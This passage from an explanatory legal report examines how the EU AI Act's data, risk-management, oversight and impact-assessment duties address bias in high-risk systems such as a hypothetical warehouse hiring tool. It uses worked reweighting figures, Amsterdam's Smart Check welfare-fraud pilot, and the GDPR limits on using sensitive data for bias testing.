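Article 10 contains the Act's main rules on data. Paragraph 1 requires anyone who develops a high-risk system by training a model to use training, validation and testing data that meet the criteria in paragraphs 2 to 4. These rules will apply to recruitment tools and other listed uses from 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Article 10* page shows the wording in force since 27 July 2026. The 2026 amendment deleted paragraph 5, which covered using sensitive personal data to find bias, and moved that subject to a new Article 4a. The *Article 10* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows the old and new wording side by side.

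Paragraph 2 requires "data governance and management practices" that suit the system's purpose, and lists eight points they must cover. Kgomosotho calls this an obligation of conduct, not of result. A provider complies by having suitable practices on each point, even if some bias remains in the data.

### The eight points in paragraph 2

| Point | Plain meaning | Source of bias it can reach |
|---|---|---|
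| (a) | Design choices | Choice of target variable and features |
| (b) | Where the data came from and, for personal data, why someone first collected them | Samples that leave people out |
| (c) | How people labelled, cleaned and combined the data | Prejudiced or inconsistent labels, deleted records |
| (d) | What the data are supposed to measure | A target or feature that stands in badly for the real quantity |
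| (e) | Whether there are enough suitable data | Under-represented groups |
| (f) | Which biases are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination | Any bias that shows in the data, especially from feedback loops |
| (g) | What the provider does to detect, prevent and reduce those biases | The biases found under (f) |
| (h) | What is missing, and how to fill the gap | Missing groups and missing outcomes |

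The warehouse tool from the earlier examples learned from 10,000 past applications labelled with the chain's hiring decisions. Its supplier would have to work through all eight points and keep a record, because the Act also requires technical documentation. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to turn the Act's requirements into detailed questions for developers of CV-screening tools.

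Under (a), the supplier would explain why it chose past hiring decisions as the target and which facts about applicants it gave the model. It is unclear what else "design choices" covers. Punzi and colleagues take it to mean choices about data, such as the format and language of the CVs. The phrase appears in a list of data practices, which supports their reading. On this reading, (a) does not cover the type of model or what the model is trained to minimise.

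Under (b), the supplier would record that the chain collected the applications to fill jobs, not to train software. The supplier should also find out where the chain advertised. If most vacancies spread by word of mouth among existing staff, the archive contains few applications from people outside their circle.

Point (c) covers labelling and cleaning. Different recruiters may have applied different standards, so the supplier needs to know who made the decisions and how. Cleaning can also introduce bias. Kgomosotho warns that developers often filter out data that deviate from the norm. If the supplier deletes every CV that its software cannot read, it may exclude many applicants who trained abroad and used an unfamiliar layout.

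Point (d) requires the provider to state its assumptions about what the data measure. The provider of a hiring system, for example, would have to write down that it treats past hiring decisions as a sign of who would do the job well, which makes the weakness of that assumption easy to see. The hospital algorithm that used medical costs as a measure of illness had the same kind of flaw. Meding and Deman both pass over (d) because it does not mention discrimination. They undervalue it, since stating these assumptions could lead a provider to discover a badly chosen target before comparing any groups. However, (d) only requires a provider to state its assumptions, not to prove them.

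Points (e) and (h) concern data missing from the archive. Only 140 of the 7,000 training examples come from people over 55, and nothing shows how rejected applicants would have performed. Under (h), the supplier must identify gaps that prevent compliance with the Act and "how those gaps and shortcomings can be addressed". For example, it could ask the chain to give work trials to some people the tool would reject. Punzi and colleagues also ask whether anyone collected the information needed to check for fairness.

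### Finding and correcting a bias

Points (f) and (g) contain the explicit duties on bias. In the earlier example, recruiters had hired 10% of minority applicants and 50% of the others. A supplier that found this gap would have good reason to expect a model trained on the archive to discriminate unlawfully, and would have to act.

The best remedy would be better labels, such as records of how well people did the job. If there are none, the supplier can reweight the data, which means making some examples count more than others in training. Overall, the chain hired 420 of 1,000 applicants, or 42%. The supplier can choose the weights so that both groups appear to have been hired at that rate:

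weight = (share of the group × share of the outcome) / share of people with both

Of all applicants, 20% were from a minority, 42% were hired, and 2% were minority applicants who were hired. Each hired minority applicant therefore counts as 0.20 × 0.42 / 0.02 = 4.2 people.

| | Actual number | Weight of each | Number after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority, hired | 20 | 4.20 | 84 |
| Minority, rejected | 180 | 0.64 | 116 |
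| Others, hired | 400 | 0.84 | 336 |
| Others, rejected | 400 | 1.16 | 464 |

After weighting, the hiring rate is 42% for both groups. It is also 42% both inside and outside district X, where most minority applicants live, so the data no longer provide a basis for the model to mark down people from X.

Reweighting requires the supplier to know each applicant's ethnicity, which raises data protection questions. It makes 20 people count as 84, so the model may learn features they share by chance, such as a former employer. Reweighting also leaves the individual decisions unchanged, so if recruiters chose the wrong 20 people from the minority, the model will still be trained on those mistakes.

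Point (f) emphasises cases where "data outputs influence inputs for future operations". This covers feedback loops, such as retraining the warehouse tool on people it helped select. According to Recital 67, as reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's website, such biases tend to grow gradually and so amplify existing discrimination, particularly against vulnerable groups. Punzi and colleagues ask developers whether rejected applicants are systematically missing from later data.

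### Representative data and the local setting

Paragraph 2 covers the provider's practices, and paragraph 3 sets requirements for the data. The data must be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose, and as complete and free of errors as possible. They must also have suitable statistical properties, including for the groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used. According to recital 67, these requirements also apply to labels.

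The Act does not explain "sufficiently representative". It could mean that each group's share of the data matches its share of applicants, or that there are enough people from each group for a reliable test. Punzi and colleagues ask about both, and the two can conflict. If 2% of the warehouse tool's 1,500 test applications come from people over 55, that is 30 people. Suppose the tool shortlists 12 of them, or 40%. The margin of error is:

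1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 30) ≈ 0.18

The true rate for older applicants could therefore plausibly be between 22% and 58%. If the system shortlisted 50% of younger applicants, the supplier could not tell whether it disadvantaged older ones. With 300 older applicants, the margin of error would shrink to about 6 percentage points. Paragraph 3 allows a combination of datasets to meet the standard, so the supplier could keep its proportionate test set and add a second one with more older applicants.

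Paragraph 4 requires data to take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the provider intends the system to be used. An archive from German warehouses may be a poor basis for a tool sold in Portugal, where qualifications and job titles differ. Proxies can also differ, and Kgomosotho gives the example of linguistic patterns that indicate a person's origin in one region but not in another. Checking the German data for proxies would not be enough for Portugal. Punzi and colleagues also note differences in how people present themselves, including how much they promote their own abilities and whether they use AI to write their applications.

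Deman points out that standard data quality frameworks usually have seven criteria, but paragraph 3 mainly addresses relevance, completeness and accuracy. Timeliness is probably the missing criterion that matters most for hiring. A complete and accurate archive from 2015 may describe jobs that have since changed, although a regulator could argue that such data fail the relevance criterion.

### Accurate records of past discrimination

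A model can learn to discriminate even from a representative archive. If the chain kept every application, the archive contains the right proportion of minority applicants and correctly records that recruiters rejected 90% of them.

Whether those rejections count as "errors" depends on the system's intended purpose, which the provider defines in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. If the supplier advertises a tool that finds the best workers, a label of "unsuitable" on a capable applicant is an error. If it advertises a tool that applies the chain's usual hiring standards, it can argue that the same label is correct. A provider could therefore weaken the requirement in paragraph 3 by how it describes the system's purpose.

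The supplier could not avoid paragraph 2(f) in the same way, because that duty depends on a bias's likely effects and applies even if every record is correct. Recital 67 supports this reading, since it mentions historical data as a typical source of bias. A supplier whose data is representative must therefore still examine it for bias.

### Systems whose provider trains nothing

Under paragraph 6, the data rules apply only to testing data if a high-risk system does not use "techniques involving the training of AI models". Such a system might draw conclusions about applicants from rules and facts that experts have encoded. It has no training data to examine, but its provider still needs a representative set of test cases.

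Paragraph 6 may matter more for tools built on large language models. Punzi and colleagues consider a supplier that uses another company's model to read CVs and score applicants, without training it further. Their questions under Article 10 cover only testing data. If they are right to limit them this way, Article 10 does not require anyone to examine the text from which the model learned its associations about women or ethnic minorities.

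The wording also allows a stricter reading. A language model is the product of training, so any system containing one arguably uses such techniques. But then the supplier would have to vouch for data it cannot see. Punzi and colleagues note that the Act requires the supplier and the model's developer to agree in writing on the information and technical access the supplier needs. A small supplier may have little power to negotiate such an agreement with a large AI developer.

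### What counts as a bias, and when is harm likely?

The Act does not define bias. Meding thinks legislators used the word in a technical sense, concerned mainly with the diversity of training data, and did not mean social or structural bias. Deman adds that statisticians use the word for systematic error and psychologists for departures from rational judgement, and that each meaning calls for different remedies. A statistician might find no bias in an archive that records every hiring decision correctly, even if a sociologist would see prejudice in those decisions.

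This is less of a problem given the rest of point (f), which requires the provider to look for biases that are likely to have certain effects. The duty therefore covers the archive if the archive is likely to produce unlawful discrimination, whatever one calls the cause. The word "likely" poses a greater difficulty.

Kgomosotho reports Meding's view that "likely" refers to a probability and does not require certainty. This fits the ordinary meaning of the word and the Act's focus on risk, but it doesn't settle how high the probability must be. It is also unclear whether the severity of the harm matters, because the Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, while point (f) mentions only likelihood.

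Suppose the warehouse supplier finds one bias that will probably move women down the ranking by a few places, and another that has a one-in-ten chance of excluding every applicant with a disability. Because point (f) uses the word "likely", a literal reading covers the first more clearly than the second, even though the second could do much more harm. The separate duty to manage risks to fundamental rights should cover both, and a sensible provider would not use the word "likely" as a reason to ignore a small chance of serious discrimination.

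Meding also objects that it is very hard, and perhaps impossible, to predict the individual outputs of larger models. A provider may therefore be unable to tell from the data alone what effects a bias will have.

### Inputs and outputs

Meding argues that, on a strict reading, point (f) covers only the data that go into a system. Most fairness measures compare a system's outputs, such as the share of men and women on a shortlist, so they do not apply directly. Methods for finding bias in input data are less developed, and the Act does not specify any.

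Meding cites other scholars who defend the focus on inputs because it addresses the root cause of bias. Their argument is convincing for prejudiced labels and missing groups. Correcting these flaws before training is better than adjusting the scores of a model that has already learned from them. But correcting the data does not help where bias has another cause, such as the type of model or compression.

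Kgomosotho considers work on input data necessary but not enough, and quotes the data journalist Meredith Broussard's remark that "all data is dirty". People decide what to collect and how to classify it, so no dataset is free of their judgements. A system can therefore meet every requirement in Article 10 and still discriminate. Lamprinoudis (2025), in *It Takes (At Least) Two to Tango*, is more favourable and suggests that the Act may complement discrimination law. The two views are compatible if Article 10 makes discrimination less common and discrimination law deals with the remaining cases.

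The rules on testing data narrow the gap that Meding describes, because a test set is useful only if someone runs the system on it and looks at the outputs. Punzi and colleagues ask developers whether error rates differ significantly between protected groups, and whether they tested for bias at every stage from reading CVs to screening applicants. The Act supports this approach by requiring providers to document how they measured "potentially discriminatory impacts".

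Article 10 sets standards for the test data but does not limit how unequal the results may be. If the test labels are the same recruiters' decisions, a discriminatory tool may appear accurate, as the St George's program would have. Because testing data are used to check a system before release, Deman concludes that Article 10 offers little protection against bias that emerges afterwards.

### Too vague or too costly?

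According to Deman, the undefined terms in Article 10 create legal uncertainty for providers. A provider cannot be sure that its data are "sufficiently representative" until an authority or court has decided a similar case. It may spend money on unnecessary checks, or omit one that a regulator later considers essential.

The toolkit by Punzi and colleagues for a single kind of recruitment tool illustrates the burden, with 94 requirements and 488 questions. Roughly 90 of the questions concern paragraphs 2 to 4 of Article 10, although the toolkit considers only testing data. They developed it with a bank that has its own compliance and software teams, which a start-up would not have.

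The Act does not require providers to answer those 488 questions, and some of them can be answered in a sentence. Article 10 also limits the burden by requiring only that data practices be "appropriate" to the system's purpose and that data be free of errors "to the best extent possible". According to recital 67, a provider can use outside companies that offer certified compliance services, including checks of its data practices. This would help a small provider that lacks expertise, but the provider would still have to pay.

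Precise rules would give providers more certainty, but a fixed minimum of, say, 300 test cases from each group could be impossible to meet for a rare disability and far too low for a system used on millions of people. The EU intends to solve this problem through technical standards, which can add detail for particular situations.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The city of Amsterdam tried to correct biased data several years before the Act's duties apply. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw obtained versions of the model and its test results. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) is the main account of their investigation, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased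 welfare fraud algorithm* contains the technical analysis.

Caseworkers already checked every application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank statements or visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city hoped a model would select fewer people and be right more often. It estimated that this would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

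Smart Check was trained on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 variables, such as an applicant's assets and whether they had received benefits before. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. A panel of benefit recipients and advocates persuaded the city to use fewer variables, but later called for the project to end. The panel considered the model disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

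To measure bias, the city compared the share of each group that the model wrongly selected for investigation. It ran the first version of the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts then checked the selected cases without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly selected 17.7% of applicants without Dutch nationality and 13.7% of Dutch applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly selected as those with a Western one.

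The city then reweighted the training data by nationality. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those involving people with a Western nationality and less to those involving people with a non-Western nationality. Among cases that had not deserved investigation, it did the opposite. In a new test on the same applications, the difference between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared.

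Full-time parents who had done nothing wrong were already more likely than other applicants to be selected, and reweighting the data widened that gap. The city had not checked for bias against parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that balancing the data by migration background would not guarantee fair treatment of groups such as women with a migration background.

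From June to August 2023, the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications. This time the investigations were real, and the bias had reversed:

| | More likely to be wrongly selected |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women, Dutch nationals |
| First model, on earlier applications | Men, people without Dutch nationality |
| Corrected model, in the live pilot | Women, Dutch nationals |

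Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly selected. The model also selected more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and was hardly better at finding applications with real problems.

According to Lighthouse Reports, the training data can explain the excess investigations. The city judged that more than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers selected only about 7% of people on benefits for investigation. A model trained on such data would predict problems too often. The city could have corrected this by raising the score needed for an investigation.

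The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, though chance may have contributed. If 800 men and 800 women had applied and the model had wrongly selected 16% of the men and 19.5% of the women, a gap that large would occur about 7% of the time even if the model treated both groups alike. But the direction of the bias changed for most of the groups in the analysis, so chance is less likely to explain the whole pattern. The figures are also somewhat uncertain. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself, and it could not fully reproduce its earlier results.

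Smart Check would probably be a high-risk system under the Act, and the city did much of what Article 10 will require. It examined historical data for bias, corrected what it found and tested the result. The pilot shows that a correction can work on one set of applications and fail on the next, which supports the view that checking data is not enough. But Article 10 might still have helped. The training cases differed greatly from ordinary applicants, and the city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation. Paragraphs 2(d) and 3 would have required it to address both problems before the pilot.

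The city had listed its bias analysis among the advantages of the new approach in its entry on the Dutch government's algorithm register (algoritmes.overheid.nl). After the pilot, project manager Paul de Koning said the city could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate. The team wanted about another year to improve it. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023 and later said that such a biased algorithm would have been very hard to justify.

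By then the city had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte. It went back to relying on caseworkers, although its own analysis had found that they wrongly selected women and Dutch nationals more often. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

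## Duties on design, oversight and use

A hiring tool can still discriminate after its provider has corrected every record in the training data, for example because training favoured the largest group of applicants or because recruiters accept the tool's ranking without reading the CVs. Other articles of the Act cover how providers design systems and how deployers use them. These articles will start to apply on the same dates as the data rules.

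### Managing risks

Article 9 requires providers to run a risk management system throughout a product's life. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, it has four steps:

1. Identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended.
2. Estimate and evaluate the risks of intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse.
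3. Evaluate other risks that emerge from data collected after the system goes on the market.
4. Adopt measures against the risks identified in step 1.

Deman points out that the fourth step refers back only to the first. Suppose the supplier of the warehouse tool tells recruiters to read every CV, but can foresee that some will reject everyone who scores below 50. The supplier would have to assess this misuse in step 2, but on a literal reading would not have to address it. Deman acknowledges that the gap may be an editorial mistake.

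Another paragraph of Article 9 counts against the literal reading. It requires providers to eliminate or reduce the risks "identified and evaluated pursuant to paragraph 2" as far as technically feasible, and paragraph 2 contains all four steps. A provider could reply that this requirement only describes how to choose the measures in step 4. But Articles 13 and 14 require warnings and human oversight for foreseeable misuse, so it would be odd if the provider could ignore the same misuse when designing the system.

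Article 9 also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information. Deman notes that providers don't even have to identify other risks, which is hard to reconcile with a law meant to prevent harm. This limit may matter little for bias. The supplier can't shorten the bus journey that makes people from district X leave sooner, but it can drop the district from the model or tell the chain about the effect.

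In order of priority, the provider must try to remove a risk through design, control any risk it cannot remove, and inform deployers and, where appropriate, train them. A provider that could fix its recruitment tool's errors about older applicants therefore cannot simply warn recruiters about them. The remaining risk must be "acceptable", but the Act sets no standard for what is acceptable. Recruitment tools do not need outside certification, so the provider makes the first judgement itself.

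Providers must also test the system before release against metrics and thresholds that they have set in advance. This could catch a bias caused by the training objective, depending on the metric and threshold. In the earlier example, model A had a slightly lower average error than model B (6.1% against 6.4%) but misjudged 25% of minority applicants, while B misjudged no more than 10% of either group. A provider that allows an average error of up to 6.2% would pass A and reject B, while one that allows an error of up to 12% for each group would do the opposite.

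Setting the threshold first makes it harder to pick whichever measure makes a model look fair, a practice Meding calls "fairness hacking". A supplier can still choose a lenient measure at the start.

### Documentation and instructions

Article 11, which requires technical documentation, is the closest the Act comes to a rule on training objectives. According to the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, providers must record in this documentation what they designed the system to optimise for, their main design choices and the reasons for them, and any trade-offs they made to meet the Act's requirements. The supplier of model A would have to record that it trained the model to minimise the average error, but would not have to try an objective that gives both groups equal weight.

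The annex also requires a description of the "system architecture", meaning how the software components fit together. The arrangement of layers inside a model, which Dooley and colleagues found to affect bias in face recognition, fits better under design choices. Either way, the provider only has to describe what it built and has no express duty to look for an equally accurate alternative that would disadvantage fewer people.

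The documentation must include the metrics used to measure "potentially discriminatory impacts", with test logs and reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. It must also give the system's accuracy for the specific groups on which the provider intends it to be used, and describe foreseeable sources of discrimination. These records could be valuable evidence, because they would make it hard for a provider to claim later that it had never noticed a gap between groups. But the annex does not specify which metric to use or how large a gap is too large.

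The provider must also identify the system's version. The Act does not mention compression, but this record could show that a supplier ran its tests on the model before compressing it.

Under the 2026 amendment, small and medium-sized companies, and companies slightly above that size, may provide the documentation in a simplified way. The Commission must create a form for this. The form could make compliance much cheaper for a start-up, but its usefulness for detecting bias will depend on how much detail the Commission asks for about design choices and tests.

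The technical documentation is for authorities and certifiers, while deployers get instructions for use under Article 13. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions must state the system's accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may create risks to fundamental rights. They must describe the system's performance for specific groups only "when appropriate", and the Act does not explain when that is.

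Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems to report performance for specific groups "when appropriate", and it is hard to see when this would be inappropriate for a recruitment tool. A warehouse chain using the tool needs to know if it is less accurate for people over 55, because a rejected applicant would sue the chain rather than the provider. The chain also needs to know how many older applicants were in the test, since a result based on only 30 people is unreliable. A careful buyer would ask for these figures in the contract instead of relying on Article 13.

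### Human oversight

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. This oversight is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the other requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

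The overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Deman describes two forms. In an error of commission, someone follows a wrong recommendation despite better evidence, as when a recruiter invites the top-ranked applicant although her CV shows that she lacks a required licence. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the system gave no prompt, as when a recruiter misses good applicants at the bottom of the ranking by never opening their CVs. Errors of omission are probably the greater danger in hiring, since nobody sees the people who were wrongly left out.

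The Act requires only awareness of automation bias, which is a weak requirement. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether it should regulate the risk directly instead. A system's design can reduce or increase this bias. If recruiters see a low score before they open a CV, they may read the CV as that of a weak applicant. The supplier could hide the score until recruiters have recorded a first opinion, but Article 14 does not specifically require this.

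The Act has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as face recognition in a station. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. If each reviewer wrongly confirms 40% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 16% (0.4 × 0.4). If the same lookalikes fool them both, the figure stays close to 40%. EU or national law can also waive the rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do the most harm.

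### Does oversight work?

The experimental evidence on human oversight is discouraging. Deman cites a study of 30 physicians in which incorrect automated diagnoses reduced accuracy from 84.86% to 41.66% among fellows, who are doctors in advanced specialist training, and from 86.38% to 27.43% among the other physicians. Expertise helped, but even the fellows got most cases wrong when the automated diagnosis was incorrect. The study was small and measured medical errors, not discrimination.

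In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose job candidates for 16 occupations, with or without advice from a simulated AI system. They controlled the quality of the CVs and used names and memberships to suggest that candidates were white, Black, Hispanic or Asian. Without AI advice, or with advice that showed no racial preference, participants chose candidates from the different groups at equal rates. When the system favoured a group, participants favoured the same group up to 90% of the time.

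Some participants were influenced even though they thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant. Doubting a system is apparently not enough to resist it, which is a problem for a rule based on awareness. Preparation may help a little, since taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand could make participants 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes about the job. The choices were hypothetical, and a real recruiter might take more care because they have to work with the new employee, or less if they have 300 CVs to read.

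*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, examined how 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. The fair system led to less gender bias, but the participants' own biases still affected the results. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness.

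The two hiring experiments differ on whether people bring their own bias. Wilson and colleagues found no racial preference without a biased system, while the Joint Research Centre found that participants' biases persisted when they used a fair one. The studies looked at different characteristics, countries and types of participant, so both findings may be right. Amsterdam's caseworkers also showed bias without a model, wrongly selecting women and Dutch nationals more often.

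The provider's tests cannot reveal a bias that reviewers add. Suppose the warehouse tool shortlists half of each group, and recruiters then remove some of the people it chose:

| | Applicants | Shortlisted by the tool | Removed by recruiters | Final rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 200 | 100 | 30 | 35% |
| Others | 800 | 400 | 40 | 45% |

The tool treats the groups equally by this measure, but the hiring process as a whole does not. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system and to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The chain could find the gap by combining the logs with its final decisions, if it knew which applicants belonged to the minority. But the duty is to monitor "the operation of the high-risk AI system", which does not clearly include the recruiters. The European Parliament and Council acknowledge in the recitals of the 2026 amendment that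 deployers' actions can result in harmful biases. The amendment therefore allows deployers to test for bias with sensitive data under strict conditions, but does not require them to.

Oversight is still useful, because a recruiter can notice that the tool has misread a foreign certificate, which no statistical test would pick up. But the evidence suggests that a provider should not leave a known bias in its system and expect recruiters to correct it.

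### Feedback loops and combined systems

Article 15(4) covers systems that continue to learn after release. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must address any feedback loops that remain. One possible measure for a hiring tool that learns from each new employee's performance is to offer work trials to some of the people it would reject.

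Deman considers "as far as possible" too vague. A bigger weakness may be that the rule on feedback loops covers only systems that keep learning. Suppose a benefits office uses a fixed formula that adds points to a person's fraud score for each past investigation. Each investigation makes the next one more likely, even if officials never find anything wrong. The formula does not keep learning after its release, so the rule does not apply. The provider must still meet its general duty to manage risks and check the original data for this kind of bias. If a provider retrains a tool every year and sells the result as a new version, Article 10 covers the new training data.

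Deman argues that the Act at least partly covers every source of bias in her analysis except bias that arises when several AI systems interact. She is right that no article mentions this bias, but Article 15(4) requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies caused by interaction with "other systems". Annex IV requires providers to document how a system can interact with other AI systems, and the Act's definition of foreseeable misuse also includes interaction with other AI systems.

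How much these rules achieve depends on who combines the models. If one company sells a single product in which three language models discuss each applicant, that product is the high-risk system, and the company must test it as a whole. The rules leave a gap when a warehouse chain buys its summarising and ranking tools from different suppliers. Each supplier can document foreseeable interactions, but neither can test its tool with every product its customers might add.

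The chain may then take on the provider's duties itself. Under the amended text, reproduced on the web page *Obligations of providers and deployers*, this happens if someone substantially modifies a high-risk system, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Using a general writing assistant to assess applicants' CVs could meet the second condition. The assistant's supplier must normally help the new provider with documentation and technical access, unless it clearly stated that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. If the chain connects two recruitment tools without substantially modifying either, it is doubtful that anyone has to test the combination for bias.

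### The data a deployer puts in

Deployers must follow the instructions for use. Article 26(4) also requires them to ensure that input data is relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose, to the extent that they control that data. Input data is the information a system receives in use, such as a new applicant's CV.

A well-trained tool can discriminate if these facts are wrong. Suppose the chain's online form lists only German forklift certificates, so a driver who qualified in Poland has to tick "none". The tool weighs certificates appropriately, but it receives a 0 for this driver instead of a 1. The chain designed the form, so the chain is responsible for correcting it. If the supplier runs the form as part of its service, the duty in Article 26(4) may not apply to the chain.

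The wording fits this problem poorly. "Representative" describes a collection of data, and one applicant's form can't represent a population. The paragraph also does not mention bias, accuracy or discrimination. A court could still hold that a form omitting foreign certificates does not provide relevant data for assessing drivers.

If a deployer has reason to think that a system presents a risk even when used according to the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the authority and the provider or distributor. This could stop a discriminatory tool quickly, but only if the deployer checks results by group. Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, and deployers must inform people when a listed system makes or helps make decisions about them. An applicant who knows about the tool can ask questions, and the Act gives some people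 a right to an explanation.

### Fundamental rights impact assessments

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. Gill-Pedro, a legal scholar at Lund University, writes that this requirement was one of the most contested parts of the Act. Parliament added it to the Commission's proposal by amendment.

The duty to assess an AI system's impact on fundamental rights applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to assess creditworthiness or to set prices and assess risk for life and health insurance. According to the European Commission's *Recital 96* page, public services may include education, healthcare, social services and housing. Systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity networks, are exempt. Commentary sometimes describes the duty as one for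 public bodies. The summary at the top of *Obligations of providers and deployers*, for example, mentions only deployers "governed by public law", although the article it reproduces covers all three groups.

| Deployer and use | Assessment required? |
|---|---|
| City council ranks job applicants | Yes |
| Private hospital providing public healthcare ranks job applicants | Probably |
| Bank scores loan applicants | Yes |
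| Private insurer prices health insurance | Yes |
| Private warehouse chain ranks job applicants | No |

The same recruitment tool could harm the same kinds of people at a hospital and a warehouse, but only the hospital would have to consider that harm in advance.

The deployer must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups this is likely to affect and what harm they might suffer. It must also explain how humans will oversee the system and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. It must then notify the authority of the results. Listing the affected groups could be useful. Amsterdam checked its welfare model for bias by nationality but not for bias against parents, and a broader list might have prompted it to check for both. But Article 27 does not require the deployer to measure bias, or to abandon the system if the assessment is unfavourable.

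Deployers may rely on earlier assessments in similar cases, including those by the provider. The 2026 amendment also lets them refer to, or copy from, an impact assessment they have made under data protection law. Reusing assessments avoids duplicate work, but a bank that copies a provider's general description of risks may learn little about its own customers.

On 16 November 2026 the Commission published a draft questionnaire for these assessments. The AI Office, the Commission's department for AI regulation, wrote it with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The questions follow the structure of Article 27, and a draft notice explains who must answer them and when. The public can comment until 15 January 2027, and the Commission is looking for deployers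 to try the draft on their own systems. Deployers will have to use the final version, which will also be available as an online tool.

### Sources of bias and the duties that address them

The table includes Article 10 because several sources of bias fall under both the data rules and the later duties.

| Source of bias | Main provisions | Left uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Badly chosen target | 9, 10(2)(a) and (d), Annex IV | No express duty to try a better target |
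| Prejudiced labels, missing groups | 10(2)–(4) | No limit on how unequal results may be |
| Proxies | 9, 10(2)(f)–(g) | No rule on when to remove one |
| Training objective | 9, Annex IV | No duty to protect small groups from a low average error |
| Model architecture | 9, Annex IV | No duty to compare alternatives |
| Compression | 9(8) | No specific rule, only general testing before release |
| Faulty input data in use | 26(4) | Data the deployer does not control |
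| Feedback loops | 10(2)(f), 15(4) | No specific duty after release for systems that do not keep learning |
| Automation bias | 14(4)(b), 26(2) | No duty to show that reviewers catch biased outputs |
| Reviewers' own bias | 26(2), indirectly | No clear duty to compare results before and after review |
| Interacting systems | 9, 15(4), Annex IV, in general terms | No clear duty to test products from separate suppliers together |

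## Sensitive data for bias testing, 2024 to 2026

To examine its data for ethnic bias, as it will have to, the supplier of the warehouse tool, the imaginary system that ranks job applicants, needs to know which applicants belong to an ethnic minority. The chain's application form doesn't include that question, and the supplier can't simply add it, because Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits organisations from using data on ethnic origin unless an exception applies. Leaving ethnicity out of the data doesn't prevent bias either, because a district can act as a proxy for ethnicity, and showing that it does requires data on both.

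### Which characteristics the GDPR restricts

Article 9 covers "special categories of personal data". A note on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 70* page lists them: data on race or ethnicity, health, genetics, religion or belief, political views, union membership, and sex life or sexual orientation, as well as biometric data used to identify someone. Four of the six characteristics that the EU's equality directives protect are on this list, as van Bekkum (2024) notes in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*:

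| Protected characteristic | Special category? |
|---|---|
| Racial or ethnic origin | Yes |
| Religion or belief | Yes |
| Disability | Yes, as health data |
| Sexual orientation | Yes |
| Sex | No |
| Age | No |

Sex and age are not on the GDPR's list of special categories of data, so a supplier can test for bias against women or people over 55 under the GDPR's ordinary rules. Nationality is not on the list either, and Amsterdam used it to test its welfare model. But it is a poor substitute for ethnicity, because such a test counts a Dutch citizen with Moroccan parents as Dutch.

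The GDPR allows organisations to use special categories of personal data with a person's explicit consent, which must be freely given. According to an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, someone applying for a mortgage may feel pressured to agree. A job applicant is in the same position. People may also refuse, and those who agree may not represent the rest. The other exceptions that might help require a specific EU or national law, and van Bekkum knew of no national law that allowed the use of such data for bias testing.

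### Article 10(5) of the 2024 text

The Act supplied such a law in Article 10(5). Providers could "exceptionally process special categories of personal data" if this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in a high-risk system, and if they met six conditions. Van Bekkum goes through the provision element by element and finds it narrow:

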